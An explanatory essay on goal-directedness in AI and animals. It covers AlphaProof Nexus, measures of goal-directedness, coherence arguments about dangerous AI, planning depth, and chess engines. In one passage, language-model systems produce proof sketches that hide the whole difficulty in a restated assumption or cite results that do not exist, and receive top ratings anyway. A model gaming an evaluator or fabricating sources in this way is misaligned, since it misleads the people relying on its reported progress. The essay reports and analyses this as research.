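AlphaProof Nexus, the 2026 successor to AlphaProof, relies more on general language models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how it searches over proof sketches, which are Lean files with placeholders for missing steps. A language model edits a sketch, Lean reports errors, and the model tries again. The full version can also call AlphaProof to fill gaps and draw on a shared population of earlier sketches. It solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, including two that had been open for 56 years, for a few hundred dollars per problem. EFE's *AlphaProof Nexus, la nueva IA capaz de resolver problemas matemáticos* (2026) reported that *Science* published the work in October.

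A basic version, with only the language model and Lean, also solved all nine, though it cost more on the harder ones. Tsoukalas and colleagues compared the two versions only on problems the full version had already solved, so the comparison does not show which would solve more of the 353.

### Where the goal is

Deep search in these systems has not needed an agent with goals of its own, because people choose the scorer, which sets the goal. In AlphaEvolve, ordinary code maintains the population and decides which programs to vary, while the language model only suggests changes. The system scores a candidate by running or checking it, and can do this thousands of times without acting in the outside world. In Demski's terms, this is selection with almost no control. The loop fits Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer, since it searches for candidates that score high on an explicit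 objective. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because its objective did not emerge from training and people can edit it directly.

People still have to state the goal. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed no more than a few hours to set up a problem, but the experts in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out which scores led to valid solutions. According to Aarhus University, its mathematician Gergely Bérczi identified suitable problems for AlphaProof Nexus and validated the system's solutions. The approach also works only where someone can build a reliable scorer, which is easier for proofs and code than for something like choosing a career.

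Some newer systems give the language model more control. In *AgentDiscover* (2026), an agent runs the search and only the scoring happens outside it. Such an agent has to keep to one aim over many decisions about what to try next, a task that AlphaEvolve's fixed loop handled for the model.

### Broad and wrong, narrow and right

An evaluator's breadth does not determine its accuracy. AlphaProof Nexus uses Lean, which is narrow but accurate, to check proofs. Lean cannot rank unfinished proofs, so the full version of the system also has language models compare sketches for plausibility, clarity and novelty. It converts the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess, and uses them to decide which sketches to build on. These judges can rate a sketch in any branch of mathematics, but their ratings can mislead. Tsoukalas and colleagues read the top-rated sketches for a sample of problems that the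 system failed to solve. Many had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved statement that repeated the theorem in slightly different words, even after the researchers told the system not to do this. Others relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Every sketch for these problems was incomplete, so a flawed one was bound to come top, but a high rating was no sign that a proof was close.

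Lean accepted none of these sketches as proofs. It can check only formal proofs, but it does so as reliably as any method in mathematics. Other narrow scorers are less reliable. *CVEvolve* (2026) describes a system that searches for ways to process scientific data, and warns that such a search can overfit its development data unless separate test data are held back.

Even an exact checker does not test whether the statement it checks is the one people meant. Lean correctly verified AlphaProof Nexus's solutions to two of the Erdős problems under one meaning of "density", but the problems' wording was then corrected to a different meaning, and the system had to solve them again. Lean also correctly verified the system's proof of a version of a problem from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. That version was about real-valued functions, and Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued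 ones.

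## What counts as pursuing a goal, and how it is tested

A thermostat, a commuter driving home by habit, a chess program and a person planning a holiday all act as if they were trying to bring something about. Whether all four pursue goals depends on the definition, and researchers use three. Under the first, a system pursues a goal if attributing that goal to it helps an observer predict its behaviour. Under the second, the system must plan towards an outcome that it represents internally. The third comes from psychologists who study animal learning. They make the outcome worthless, or stop the action from producing it, and count the behaviour as goal-directed if it changes at once. All three definitions include the person planning a holiday, but they disagree about the thermostat and the commuter. Hybrid agents, which act partly out of habit, are hard to classify for the same reason.

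### When a goal predicts the behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in taking the intentional stance toward a system, which means treating it as having goals, when doing so helps us predict what it does. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) bases a numerical measure on this idea. The measure, *maximum-entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better an observer predicts a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random.

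They illustrate it with a mouse that has cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. An observer who guesses at random gives each direction a probability of a half, and the average logarithm of that probability is ln 0.5, or −0.69. An observer who assumes that the mouse is after cheese also has to allow for mistakes. The method therefore considers every level of competence, and for each level uses the most random behaviour that achieves it, so that the observer assumes nothing about the mouse beyond its goal. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the prediction is

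P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

where β (beta) measures competence. A β of 0 means moving at random, and a very large β means almost never making a mistake. The value that best fits this mouse is ln 2, which gives a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, so the mouse scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

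Doubling the value of the cheese does not change the score, and a system that cannot affect an outcome scores 0 for that outcome. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because always avoiding the cheese is no more likely to happen by accident than always reaching it.

By this measure, a thermostat can score as well as the perfect mouse. If it turns the heating on whenever the room is below 19 degrees and off otherwise, the goal of keeping the room at 19 degrees predicts every decision, so it scores 0.69 per decision. The commuter's habit also scores highly for the goal of getting home, until the commuter moves house. A chess program can score much higher because it chooses among more options. In a position with 30 legal moves, a goal that singled out the move the program played would add 3.4 to its score. People's scores depend on which goals the observer tests.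 Someone who leaves every party at eleven may look erratic until the observer tests the goal of catching the last train.

In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues scored the best possible behaviour for an agent that had to reach a target area next to a cliff. The score for reaching the target fell as they enlarged it, because a larger target is easier to reach by luck. When the method instead searched for the goal that best fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so the narrower goal of reaching those squares explained its behaviour better than the goal it had been given.

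An observer does not always have to wait for a distant outcome to test whether an agent is pursuing it. If the agent's choices can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, its goal-directedness score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. A low score for tomorrow therefore rules out a high score for next week, but a high score for tomorrow leaves open whether the agent is aiming at anything later.

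The score also depends on which outcomes the observer measures. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions count as the outcome. Scoring a language model on the text it writes would therefore be of little use, and a useful measurement has to include the text's effects. If the observer never measures what the system is steering, the score is misleadingly low.

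Another limitation is that the score covers only the situations that arise. Two almost identical systems can get very different scores if a different first step leads them to different situations. A habit and a plan for driving home produce the same journeys, and so the same score, until the home or the road changes. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that understanding a system's internal workings could help with both problems, but they consider the methods for this too immature to replace studying behaviour.

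### What happens inside

The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses an example from AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who compares two programs that play noughts and crosses. One looks ahead through the possible moves, assuming that both players play as well as they can, and picks the best. The other looks up the move for each position in a giant table. Both make exactly the same moves, so no measure based on their games can distinguish them. Yet the program that looks ahead seems more goal-directed because of what happens inside it.

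On this account, a system pursues a goal if it represents an outcome and chooses its actions by working out which of them lead there. A chess program that searches meets this definition, and so does a person who compares flights and hotels. A thermostat does not, because it compares one number with another and does not predict what the heating will do. A habitual commuter does not either, because familiar junctions prompt each turn. When making coffee, the person who compared flights may neither represent an outcome nor work out which actions lead to it.

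The post connects Shah's example to a distinction in a standard textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. Learning a model of the environment and using it to work out what to do resembles goal-directed behaviour in animals, while learning only which actions have been rewarded resembles habit.

In the discussion below the post, Shah accepts only part of this. He thinks agents that plan with a model are typically goal-directed, but that powerful agents without one usually are too, such as AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which learned to play complex video games. He also finds a program that leaves a maze by always following the right-hand wall "somewhat goal-directed". The program has no model of the maze, but it works in any maze whose walls are all connected. He sees a continuous spectrum between habit and goal-directedness, and says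 that people who disagree tend to believe intelligence needs something like search.

It makes sense to treat goal-directedness as a spectrum in hybrid agents, whose lookahead depth varies. But when the search is short, the evaluator determines most of the goal, so looking for a plan inside the agent would reveal only part of what it pursues.

### Taking away the reason to act

Animals cannot explain their plans, so psychologists test for goals by changing an animal's situation and observing its behaviour. In one such test, *outcome devaluation*, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then feeds it until it is full, so that food is worth little to it. If the rat presses less as soon as it sees the lever again, its pressing depended on what the food was worth. If it presses as before, it was acting from habit. The drop must appear before the lever delivers any more food,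 because a rat that presses and receives food it does not want may simply learn to stop.

In the companion test, the experimenter keeps the food desirable but changes the setup so that pressing no longer affects whether it arrives. Miller, Ludvig and colleagues, in *Re-aligning models of habitual and goal-directed decision-making*, describe both tests as the usual way to classify an action. The action is goal-directed if it adjusts to the change and habitual if it does not. Habits take a long time to form when more pressing brings proportionately more food. They form faster when food becomes available only after an interval, because extra pressing then gains little. Damage to specific parts of the brain can also make an animal's behaviour more habitual or more goal-directed.

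A commuter who has just moved but goes to his old home out of habit fails the test. A thermostat gives a mixed result. If someone turns the dial down, it adjusts immediately, although this arguably rewrites its rule rather than making warmth less valuable to it. If the boiler breaks, it keeps calling for heat indefinitely. A chess program with a new rule in its world model will use that rule in its next search, even if its evaluator still scores positions by the old rules. But if the aim changes from winning to losing, an evaluator trained for winning keeps steering the program toward winning positions. A person on holiday who finds the museum closed usually goes somewhere else.

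An agent can pass the devaluation test without lookahead. The goat with successor features, described earlier, needed only its stored predictions to switch paths when it became thirsty, but a landslide would have made those predictions wrong. So the goat can adjust when the value of an outcome changes, but not when its actions start to have different effects. Miller and colleagues mention such stored predictions as a way to keep some of the flexibility of planning with less computation, and describe a continuum of algorithms that use more or less of a model.

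They also question whether habits involve value at all. They propose that habits come from a system that repeats whatever the animal has often done in a situation, regardless of how it turned out. This system also learns from actions that the goal-directed system chose, so deliberate choices can turn into habits. In one simulation, an action was rewarded half the time and an alternative never was, until the rewards swapped after 1,000 trials. The goal-directed part soon learned that the alternative was better, but the habitual part went on favouring the old action until the agent had chosen the new one consistently. On this view, a learned value function belongs with the goal-directed system, because it at least tracks how good things are. The evaluator of a hybrid agent is then not strictly a habit, though like a habit it can be out of date when the world changes.

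### Coherent choices need not aim at anything

Someone who would pay a penny to swap a banana for an apple, another to swap the apple for a cherry, and a third to swap the cherry for the banana can end up with the same banana and three pennies less, and can then do it again. *Coherence arguments* start from examples like this. Their conclusion is that an agent, whatever it cares about, does best by giving outcomes consistent numerical values and choosing the action with the highest expected value, which economists call maximising expected utility.

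Some people have used these arguments to predict that advanced AI will be dangerous. They reason that a highly capable system will avoid such losses, so it will maximise expected utility, and so it will single-mindedly pursue goals that may conflict with ours. Shah objected to the last step because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, reconstructs his argument with a creature that lies on the ground and twitches. The creature perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 if it does exactly what it in fact does at each moment, and 0 otherwise, but nobody would call it goal-directed or worry about its ambitions.

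The circle of swaps has the same problem, because an agent might value the whole sequence of trades. In Grace's example, a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly back ends up in the same place with less money, but has not been cheated. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states more generally that for any history of behaviour, some utility function ranks it above all others. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directedness.

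Grace has two replies of her own. The first is that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, while predictions about AI are about what is likely. Coherence can make some kinds of behaviour more probable without ruling any out.

Her second reply is that an agent's coherence depends on what it actually prefers, not on whether an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. She imagines an assistant program that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 for less than the original $5 bought. If the program prefers better memberships and more money but weighs the two inconsistently from one offer to the next, it is wasting money by its own standards, even though an observer could say it wanted exactly this sequence. The program,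 its makers or its users then have a reason to correct the inconsistency. Competition may also favour programs that waste less.

She expects such corrections to make agents more goal-directed, because an agent that sometimes works for an outcome and sometimes against it has less effect than one that pursues it consistently. A correction is also far more likely to produce a consistent version of the old preferences than a desire for one exact sequence of twitches. But she does not know how strong this pressure is, and notes that people remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years. It is also unclear whether the arguments apply to a system with nothing like preferences.

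Restricting what a goal may be about also answers the objection. The twitching creature looks coherent only because its goal covers its own movements or the entire history of the world. MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring goals over chosen outcomes that leave out the system's actions, so twitches that don't affect those outcomes score 0. The argument for danger also needs the premise that advanced systems will care about outcomes. Training offers some support for this premise, since a program rewarded for winning games or writing working code gets no credit for a particular sequence of moves. This support comes from how people train the system, not from coherence, and it has to be argued for each kind of training.

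### How many steps people plan

The hybrid agent's formula adds the rewards of k simulated steps to a stored estimate of all later rewards. In *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016) tested whether people choose this way, which they call "plan-until-habit".

Thirty students at London universities played a three-stage game. At the first stage, they chose between two pictures, each of which led to one of two second-stage states with probability 0.7 and otherwise to the other. There they chose between two more pictures, each of which led to one of four end states with probability 0.7 and otherwise to another. One end state at a time held a point, which stayed there for about five trials and then moved to one of the other three. Players earned between £7 and £30, depending on how many points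 they collected. Half had 2 seconds to respond at each stage and played 350 trials, while the rest had 700 milliseconds and played 500.

At the first choice, a player could have a lookahead depth of 2, which covers the whole game, or simulate one step and use a stored value for the second-stage state, or choose from stored values alone. These are k = 2, k = 1 and k = 0. Keramati and colleagues could not observe the depth directly, so they inferred it from the *stay probability*, which is how often a player repeats the first choice made on the previous trial. What a player should do after winning a point depends on k and on whether the two moves of the previous trial went the common way or the rare way:

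| Moves on the previous, rewarded trial | k = 2 | k = 1 | k = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, then common | Repeat | Repeat | Repeat |
| Common, then rare | Switch | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare, then common | Switch | Switch | Repeat |
| Rare, then rare | Repeat | Switch | Repeat |

Suppose a player's first move leads to its common outcome, the second leads to its rare one, and the player finds the point. That end state is easier to reach from the other second-stage state, so a player who simulates both steps switches their first choice. A player who simulates one step knows only that the second-stage state they visited led to the point, so they repeat their first choice to try to return there. A player who simulates nothing repeats whatever choice was rewarded.

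Real players follow these patterns only as tendencies, so the test combines the stay probabilities. The full-planning score adds the probabilities for the two cases in which a full planner would repeat the first choice and subtracts those for the two in which it would switch. The one-step score is calculated the same way from the one-step column of the table. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a player repeats the first choice 80%, 50%, 30% and 60% of the time, in the order of the table. The full-planning score is 0.8 + 0.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.6, and the one-step score is 0.8 + 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.4. This player shows signs of both kinds of planning, because a pure full planner would have a one-step score of 0 and a pure one-step planner would have a full-planning score of 0. A purely habitual player would score 0 on both.

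Both groups showed clear signs of full planning. The group with 700 milliseconds also showed one-step planning, after both rewarded and unrewarded trials. In the group with 2 seconds, one-step planning was clear only after unrewarded trials. After rewarded trials it was not statistically significant (p = 0.073), which Keramati and colleagues say may be because there were fewer of them. Full planning was stronger in the group with more time. One-step planning was stronger in the 700-millisecond group after rewarded trials (p = 0.034), but the groups did not differ significantly after unrewarded ones (p = 0.9).

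They then fitted models that mixed planning depths. At the first choice, the best mixture for both groups combined full planning with one-step planning and left out pure habit. One-step planning had more weight in the group under time pressure. At the second stage, where only one step remained, the weight of stored values was 0.37 in the group with 2 seconds and 0.59 in the group with 700 milliseconds. People who relied more on stored values at one stage also tended to do so at the other.

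This explanation depends on the stored values because only the end states held points. A player who simulated one step and assigned no value to what came next would have no reason to prefer either of the first two pictures, so the pattern in the table's middle column requires an evaluator where the simulation stops.

The small game and sample limit the result. Each group had only fifteen people, all students in their twenties. Because the game had two steps to plan, it can show that people sometimes stop early, but not how far ahead they would look in a longer problem. The weights describe a mixture over many trials, not how deeply anyone planned on a particular one. The experiment also did not reduce the value of the points, so it did not test for habit the way psychologists do in rats. If Miller and colleagues are right that habits do not involve values, the players were combining planning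 with learned values rather than with habits.

Sezener, Dezfouli and Keramati (2019), in *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values*, later proposed a reason why time pressure should reduce planning depth. In their model, an agent simulates another step only if the expected gain from possibly changing its mind exceeds the reward it could have earned elsewhere in that time. Discounting makes the uncertainty of a stored value matter less at greater depth. If the value has variance σ² and γ = 0.9, it contributes γ⁴σ², or 0.66σ², to the variance of the total after two simulated steps, and γ⁶σ², or 0.53σ², after three. Reducing uncertainty is useful only where it could change the choice, so a path that is almost certainly worse than the others is not worth exploring. In simulations, agents following this rule plan less under time pressure and shift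 from planning to habit as training goes on.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what an agent must have learned if it can achieve a wide range of goals. They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to next states with fixed probabilities, the agent always sees the current state, and it can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. In their example, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs or find an engineer and report the fault.

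For every goal of up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ (delta) times the best possible chance. This condition is a *regret bound*. With δ = 0.5, an agent must succeed at least 40% of the time on a goal that the best possible agent achieves 80% of the time.

Richens and colleagues prove that anyone who can observe such an agent's choices for different goals can calculate a model of its environment. Let P be the true probability that an action in some state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate calculated from the agent's choices. Then, for n greater than 1, the error is at most

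|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Suppose an action works half the time (P = 0.5) and an agent has δ = 0.5. If the agent can handle 101 subgoals in sequence, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1, so the estimate of P lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With 11 subgoals, the error could be as large as 0.32. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have accurate knowledge if it can handle long enough sequences of subgoals. Rare events are an exception, because the error can be larger than the probability itself. If P = 0.01, the same agent with 101 subgoals could have an error of 0.02, so it need not know that the event can happen.

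The proof uses goals that force the agent to choose between two incompatible options. For example, the agent's first move might commit it either to seeing a switch work more than 60 times in 100 tries, or to seeing it work 60 times or fewer. A competent agent will tend to pick the more likely option. Changing the number 60 and noting where the agent's choice flips gives an estimate of how often the switch works.

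They also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so they did not meet the theorem's condition, but the average error still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

However, Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent need not encode any of these probabilities if it pursues only immediate goals, which it must achieve with its very next step. They construct an agent that makes the best choice for every immediate goal whatever the value of a given probability, so no one can infer that value from its choices. An agent needs a model only when its goals have several parts spread over time.

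The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues say explicitly that it does not show whether the agent uses that information to plan. A reactive agent, with k = 0, could satisfy the condition if it had been trained extensively enough, and it would then encode a model that it never ran forward. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) separates three uses of knowledge about the world: planning at the moment of choice, generating simulated experience for training, and acting directly through a learned policy. Only the first is search in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues had in mind when they defined mesa-optimizers. The theorem also does not test whether something pursues goals, since it assumes that the agent achieves them.

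### Coherence, change of goal and change of route

These accounts yield three practical tests, none of which requires examining the agent's internals. An agent can pass one and fail another.

An agent passes the test of *coherence* if its choices across many situations serve one stable set of outcomes. The observer has to name the outcomes in advance and exclude the agent's own actions from them; otherwise the twitching creature passes. The gym assistant fails if the outcomes are money and access to the gym. A thermostat passes, but with only two actions and one outcome, it has had little opportunity to fail.

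In a *change of goal* test, an outcome gains or loses value, and the agent passes if its behaviour changes before it has had time to relearn. The outcome's value must change for the agent itself, as the value of food does for a rat that has just eaten. Telling an agent to want something else may test only whether it obeys. The goat with successor features passes if its features cover the new goal. A chess program built only to win fails, although it may pursue that one goal extremely well.

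In a *change of route*, the outcome keeps its value but the usual way of reaching it stops working. The agent passes if it finds another way. A driver who works out a detour around a closed road passes, but the thermostat with the broken boiler and the goat after the landslide fail.

Even a perfect agent can pass the goal test and fail the route test. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt to show that adapting to changes in the environment takes strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in an unchanged one. For example, if two things in an environment always change together, an agent can reach any goal there without knowing which causes the other, but it may need to know once something breaks the link.

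## Four agents compared: shallow or deep search, narrow or broad evaluator

A courier leaves a depot by one of two roads. The left road reaches a parcel worth 10 on the third step, and the right road reaches a charger worth 4 on the second. All roads are one-way, and nothing else is worth anything. The run ends when the courier reaches the parcel or the charger, or tries to continue where there is no road. With γ = 0.9, the left road is worth 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 and the right road is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the courier should go left.

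Four agents could make this choice, two shallow (k = 1) and two deep (k = 3). At each depth, one agent has a narrow evaluator, a list of scores stored while the parcel was worth 10. The other has a broad evaluator, which can score for any goal someone names and is accurate in unfamiliar places. All four use the same world model and get the current value of a prize right whenever their simulation reaches it.

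On an ordinary day the four agents behave identically, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching ordinary runs. The shallow agents simulate one step and use their evaluators to score the first place on the left at 9 and the first place on the right at 4. That gives 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 for left and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for right. The deep agents simulate both runs to the end, so they never need an evaluator, and get the same two numbers.

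### A cancelled parcel, a collapsed road and a dead end

Suppose the customer cancels the order, so the parcel is now worth nothing and the courier should go right. The shallow narrow agent looks up its stored score of 9, scores left at 8.1 and goes left. It then continues to the next place, which has a stored score of 10. Its single simulated step reaches the worthless parcel only from there, when the charger is already out of reach. A second step of lookahead would not have helped, because the simulation of a narrow agent with k = 2 stops one step short of the parcel, so the agent still scores left at 0.81 × 10 = 8.1.

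The other three agents go right because they score left at 0. The deep agents get this score by simulating the third step, where they find a prize of 0. The shallow broad agent gets it by rescoring the first place on the left for the new goal.

Now suppose the parcel is worth 10 again, but the road beyond the first place on the left collapsed overnight. The world model includes the collapse, but neither evaluator accounts for it, since even the broad one takes only a place and a goal as inputs. Both shallow agents score the first place on the left at 9, go there and get stuck. Both deep agents simulate a second step, find no road and score left at 0, so they go right.

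The deep agents avoid the hole here because their world model predicts that a run ends when there is no road. If it instead predicted that the courier would wait at the edge of the hole, the simulation would stop after three steps at a place that both evaluators still score at 9. Left would then be worth 0.729 × 9 = 6.56, and the deep agents would drive to the hole too. Discounting alone would bring the score below 3.6 only if they simulated at least nine steps. This mistake is plausible, since MuZero also keeps using its predicted values after a simulated game has ended.

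For the last change, the left road is intact again, and a new one-way side road leads from the depot to an empty dead end three steps away. The narrow evaluator has no experience of the dead end and happens to score it at 30. The deep narrow agent simulates three steps and scores the side road at 0.729 × 30 = 21.87, far above the 8.1 for left, so it takes the side road. After one step, its search reaches past the dead end and shows that nothing follows, but the agent can't turn back. With k = 4, it would have found this out at the depot.

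The shallow narrow agent never simulates as far as the dead end. If its evaluator gives the first place on the side road an ordinary score, such as 2, it goes left and collects the parcel. Both broad agents score the side road at 0 and go left too.

| Agent | Ordinary day | Parcel worthless | Road collapsed | Side road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow, narrow (k = 1) | Left | Left (wrong) | Left (wrong) | Left |
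| Shallow, broad (k = 1) | Left | Right | Left (wrong) | Left |
| Deep, narrow (k = 3) | Left | Right | Right | Side road (wrong) |
| Deep, broad (k = 3) | Left | Right | Right | Left |

### What depth and breadth can do for each other

Deeper search can make up for a narrow evaluator, but only as far as the search reaches. If the cancelled parcel were on the fourth step, the deep narrow agent would stop one step short, look up a stored value of 10, score left at 7.29 and wrongly go left. The shallow broad agent would still choose correctly, even with the parcel twenty steps away, because its evaluator takes the cancellation into account without the search having to reach the parcel.

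A broad evaluator does not make up for shallow search when the world has changed and the evaluator has not been updated. A road collapse changes one prediction in the world model, about what happens after the first place on the left, but it makes the evaluator's score wrong for every place from which the best route used that road. A model that stores local facts is therefore quicker to correct than an evaluator that stores their consequences, and lookahead lets an agent act on the correction immediately. An evaluator that took road reports as an input could avoid the mistake, as the cyclist's could by taking account of the clouds, but someone would have to know beforehand that road reports mattered and train the evaluator on enough of them.

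Searching deeper fixed two of the narrow agent's mistakes but introduced a new one. A deeper search ends in more places, some of which the evaluator may overrate. Giving the deep agent a broad evaluator removed this mistake, because the broad evaluator is, by assumption, accurate even in places it has never seen. A learned evaluator would not be guaranteed to be accurate there.

Even the deep broad agent can fail. Suppose the parcel is on the fifth step and the road collapses after the fourth place. The agent's search stops at the third place, which its evaluator scores at 9, so left gets a value of 6.56. The agent goes left and never reaches the parcel. If the collapse is missing from the world model, all four agents drive to the hole.

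The cancelled order tests whether an agent adapts to a change of goal, and the collapsed road tests whether it adapts to a change of route. The shallow broad agent passes the goal test and fails the route test, like the goat with successor features. The deep narrow agent passes both but still drives into a dead end, so an agent that passes both tests may be unreliable in any situation its evaluator has not encountered.

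### Newell's chart of preparation and deliberation

Allen Newell drew a related chart in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). One axis is preparation, the knowledge a system has stored before a problem arrives. The other is deliberation, the work it does once it has the problem. A system can reach a given level of performance with a lot of one and a little of the other, or with a moderate amount of both.

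Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, note that a program with perfect knowledge would not need search and one that searched exhaustively would not need knowledge, but that neither is feasible in an interesting game. Real programs lie in between, and they derived their own version of this trade-off from experiments in chess, Othello and checkers.

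The value of an extra step of search depends on the game. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997), in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, report that a chess program that looks one move further than an otherwise identical opponent scores roughly 80% of the points. In earlier experiments, this advantage stayed about the same in chess as both programs searched deeper, but shrank in Othello and checkers. Junghanns and colleagues argue that the steady gain in chess is misleading and comes from peculiarities of chess and chess programs.

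People cannot choose freely between preparation and deliberation. In *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989) list ten requirements that could have shaped the human mind, including operating in real time and using vast amounts of knowledge. Acting in real time limits deliberation. In a detailed and competitive world, they argue, a mind needs a very large memory because there is so much worth knowing. Together, these two requirements push a mind towards preparation, and a person with a second to react has to rely on what they already know.

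Newell's axes differ from lookahead depth and evaluator generality. Deliberation includes the number of alternatives a system examines as well as the number of steps. Preparation is how much a system knows, and a system can know a lot about one narrow subject. The chart also compares systems by how well they perform a task. On the day of the cancelled order, the shallow broad courier and the deep narrow courier perform equally well, so they would lie on the same curve of equal performance. The chart would not show that they perform differently when a road collapses.

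### Chess with and without search

Chess programs have combined preparation and deliberation in almost every proportion. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied mostly on deliberation. It examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, or 100 million a second, according to Simon and Munakata (1997) in *AI Lessons*. Twenty years later, the open-source program Stockfish worked in much the same way. It examined 70 million positions a second and scored them with human-designed features such as pawn structure and king safety.

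*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish with one minute per move. At 80,000 positions a second, AlphaZero could examine about 4.8 million positions per move, while Stockfish could examine about 4.2 billion. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

One neural network, which AlphaZero trained by playing against itself, serves as both evaluator and proposal policy in a tree search like MuZero's. *Chess AI* (2021) gives the rule for what to simulate next, which is to follow the move with the highest value of

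Q + C·P·√N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value found so far through this move, P is the network's probability for it, N is how often the search has tried any move from this position, n is how often it has tried this one, and C sets how much the search explores. Suppose C is 1 and one move has P = 0.5 and has averaged a value of 0.1, while another has P = 0.01 and is untried, with a Q of 0. The search would try the first move about 190 times before trying the second. If the network gives a strong move too low a probability, a short search can therefore miss it.

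The match conditions were open to dispute. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with 1 GB of memory for stored positions, while AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips. *Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) cites a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 games and Stockfish won 6, and mentions a debate over whether more hardware would have helped Stockfish.

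Stockfish has since adopted a small, fast neural network as its evaluator. In a computer-chess forum thread, *Search speed vs evaluation complexity*, one poster puts its speed at millions of positions a second, against tens of thousands for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) gives April 2026 Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela. A player who is D rating points ahead should take a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the game points, so Stockfish's 208-point lead should give it about 77%. The program that searches more positions with a faster evaluator is again ahead.

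### Grandmaster strength from stored judgement

Some chess networks rely entirely on preparation and play without any search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict the scores Stockfish gave to every legal move in every position from 10 million games between people. Computing these 15 billion scores would have taken a single processor over 24 years. To play, the network scores each legal move and picks the highest, without simulating what follows. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the site Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

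Memorization cannot explain this, because almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. The network can evaluate a wide range of positions, but only in chess and only with respect to winning.

Ruoss and colleagues also ran a tournament between their networks and other programs, some of which they tested both with and without search. The players with only a value network score the position after each legal move, so their lookahead depth is 1.

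| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, move probabilities only | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, values only | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations per move | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, move probabilities only | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, values only | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | 2858 | 99.6% |
| 270-million-parameter network, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
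| Stockfish 16, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s for the whole position | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search added 478 points to AlphaZero's value network and 440 to Leela's, so the better evaluator gained almost as much as the worse one. Leela looking one move ahead came within 52 points of AlphaZero running 400 simulations. In Newell's terms, the two are close to the same curve of equal performance, with Leela relying more on preparation and AlphaZero more on deliberation. Ruoss and colleagues warn that the programs differ in their training and in how much game history they take as input, so small differences between families of programs mean little.

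The two versions of Stockfish spent about the same total time on a position. One divided it evenly among the legal moves, and the other, which could divide it unevenly, gained 224 points. Spending as much time on bad moves as on good ones presumably leaves less time to search the good ones deeply.

Later networks reached similar strength with less computation. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a network that better represents the geometry of the board. Using move probabilities alone, it was rated 2347, compared with 2299 on the same scale for the network of Ruoss and colleagues, and it needed about a thirtieth of the computation. It was trained on 500 million games that an earlier program had played against itself, searching at every move.

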